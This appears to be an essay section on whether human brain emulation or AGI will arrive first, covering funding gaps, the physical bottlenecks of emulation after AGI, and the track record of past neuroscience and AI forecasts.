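Early AGI would probably bring emulation forward, because AI could do much of the research. If AGI arrives around 2033, emulation might therefore follow it well before the neuroscientists' date of 2125.

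### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of people working on emulation worldwide at fewer than 500. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over the past ten years, not counting medical research on the brain, and only a small part of that went towards emulation.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Much, but not all, of this is for AI data centres. At about $2 billion a day, the four companies would spend ten years' worth of basic neuroscience funding in about four days.

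The imbalance makes it more likely that AGI comes first, but it also makes the emulation dates easier to change. Schons thinks that $100 million or so could pay for a serious attempt at a fly or zebrafish emulation. The four companies would spend that much in a little over an hour. He estimates that a first mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion. A large AI company could afford both if it decided emulation was worthwhile.

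Funding can't speed up every step, however. New researchers need years of practical training, and mice have to mature before anyone can study their memories. More funding would probably bring Schons's date closer to a true median estimate, but it is much less likely to produce a human emulation by the early 2030s.

### How soon emulation would follow AGI

If AGI comes first, it could take over much of the emulation research. A rough estimate from 2026, written with an AI model's help, suggests that a human emulation would then take at least about a year, even with AI far better than any human researcher. The remaining work is mostly physical:

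1. Grow neurons in dishes and measure how they change with activity.
2. Scan and emulate at least one mouse, to check that the scan captures everything important.
3. Preserve, expand and image a human brain. The chemistry alone takes several weeks.

The estimate is about six months if everything works the first time and the project can spend around $10 billion, but realistically a year or more.

Schons accepts that AI will speed up some of the work enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Suppose emulation would take 20 years without AGI, with 15 years of analysis and software and five of laboratory work. If AI did the analysis and software 100 times faster, the project would still take a little over five years, which is about four times faster overall.

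In both views, AI can't remove the physical steps, but the views differ on how often a team would have to repeat them. If the first mouse emulation failed because the scan missed a molecule, the team would have to prepare and scan another mouse, and might need several attempts. It would also have to test long-term learning. An emulation running at five times human speed would take 73 days to live through a year, so a fault that appeared only after ten years of experience would take two years to find.

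The shortage of microscopes is another reason to expect brain emulation to take more than a year after AGI. Imaging a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and manufacturers make only a few hundred research microscopes of roughly the right kind each year. AI could help design better ones and run the factories, but somebody would still have to build the factories. It therefore seems more plausible that emulation would arrive a few years after AGI than one year after, and it could take much longer if nobody with enough money wanted an emulation by then.

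### How past forecasts turned out

Emulation has a poor record with ambitious deadlines. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build a detailed digital model of a rodent's brain. In 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. Nobody had done so by 2019, and even the Fudan simulation, which relied on guessed wiring, did not appear until 2024.

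The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with some of the same goals and a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. According to Schons, the project produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected. Blue Brain published a model of part of a rat's brain with 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the neurons in a whole rat brain.

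Schons points out that nobody had even a computer model of a worm when Blue Brain began, whereas researchers now have complete fly connectomes and much better recordings. That is a fair reason to expect more progress in the next 20 years than in the last 20. But Markram also had new tools and a large budget, and his failure is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that assume neuroscience will keep up with engineering.

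AI forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Of the first five to fall due, it grades only one as correct, the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest claims, so its sample is weak evidence about careful forecasters.

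Careful forecasters have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. The institute's 2026 panel came close to doing so again. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

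Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He says that anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

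AGI forecasts have also changed a lot. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By February 2026 it was seven years away, although the forecast date had moved two years later over the previous year. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The project's most optimistic forecaster gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, the whole team expected one in 2027. Because these forecasts can move by a year or more in three months, they are a poor guide to the exact year.

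These records weaken the case for emulation coming first. It has a good chance of doing so only if AGI is slow to arrive and emulation keeps to an optimistic schedule. But forecasters who expected slower AI progress have recently been less accurate, and the most ambitious emulation project missed its date. These patterns may not continue, since benchmarks are much easier to predict than AGI, and one project's failure is weak evidence about what a new generation of microscopes will make possible.

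Several forecasts will soon be easy to check. The AI Futures Project's date is the end of 2027. Zvi says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. Eon's mouse emulation is due at about the same time. Schons's forecast of three to eight years for a fly or zebrafish emulation ends in 2034. If neither animal has been convincingly emulated by then, a human emulation in the late 2040s will look very unlikely.
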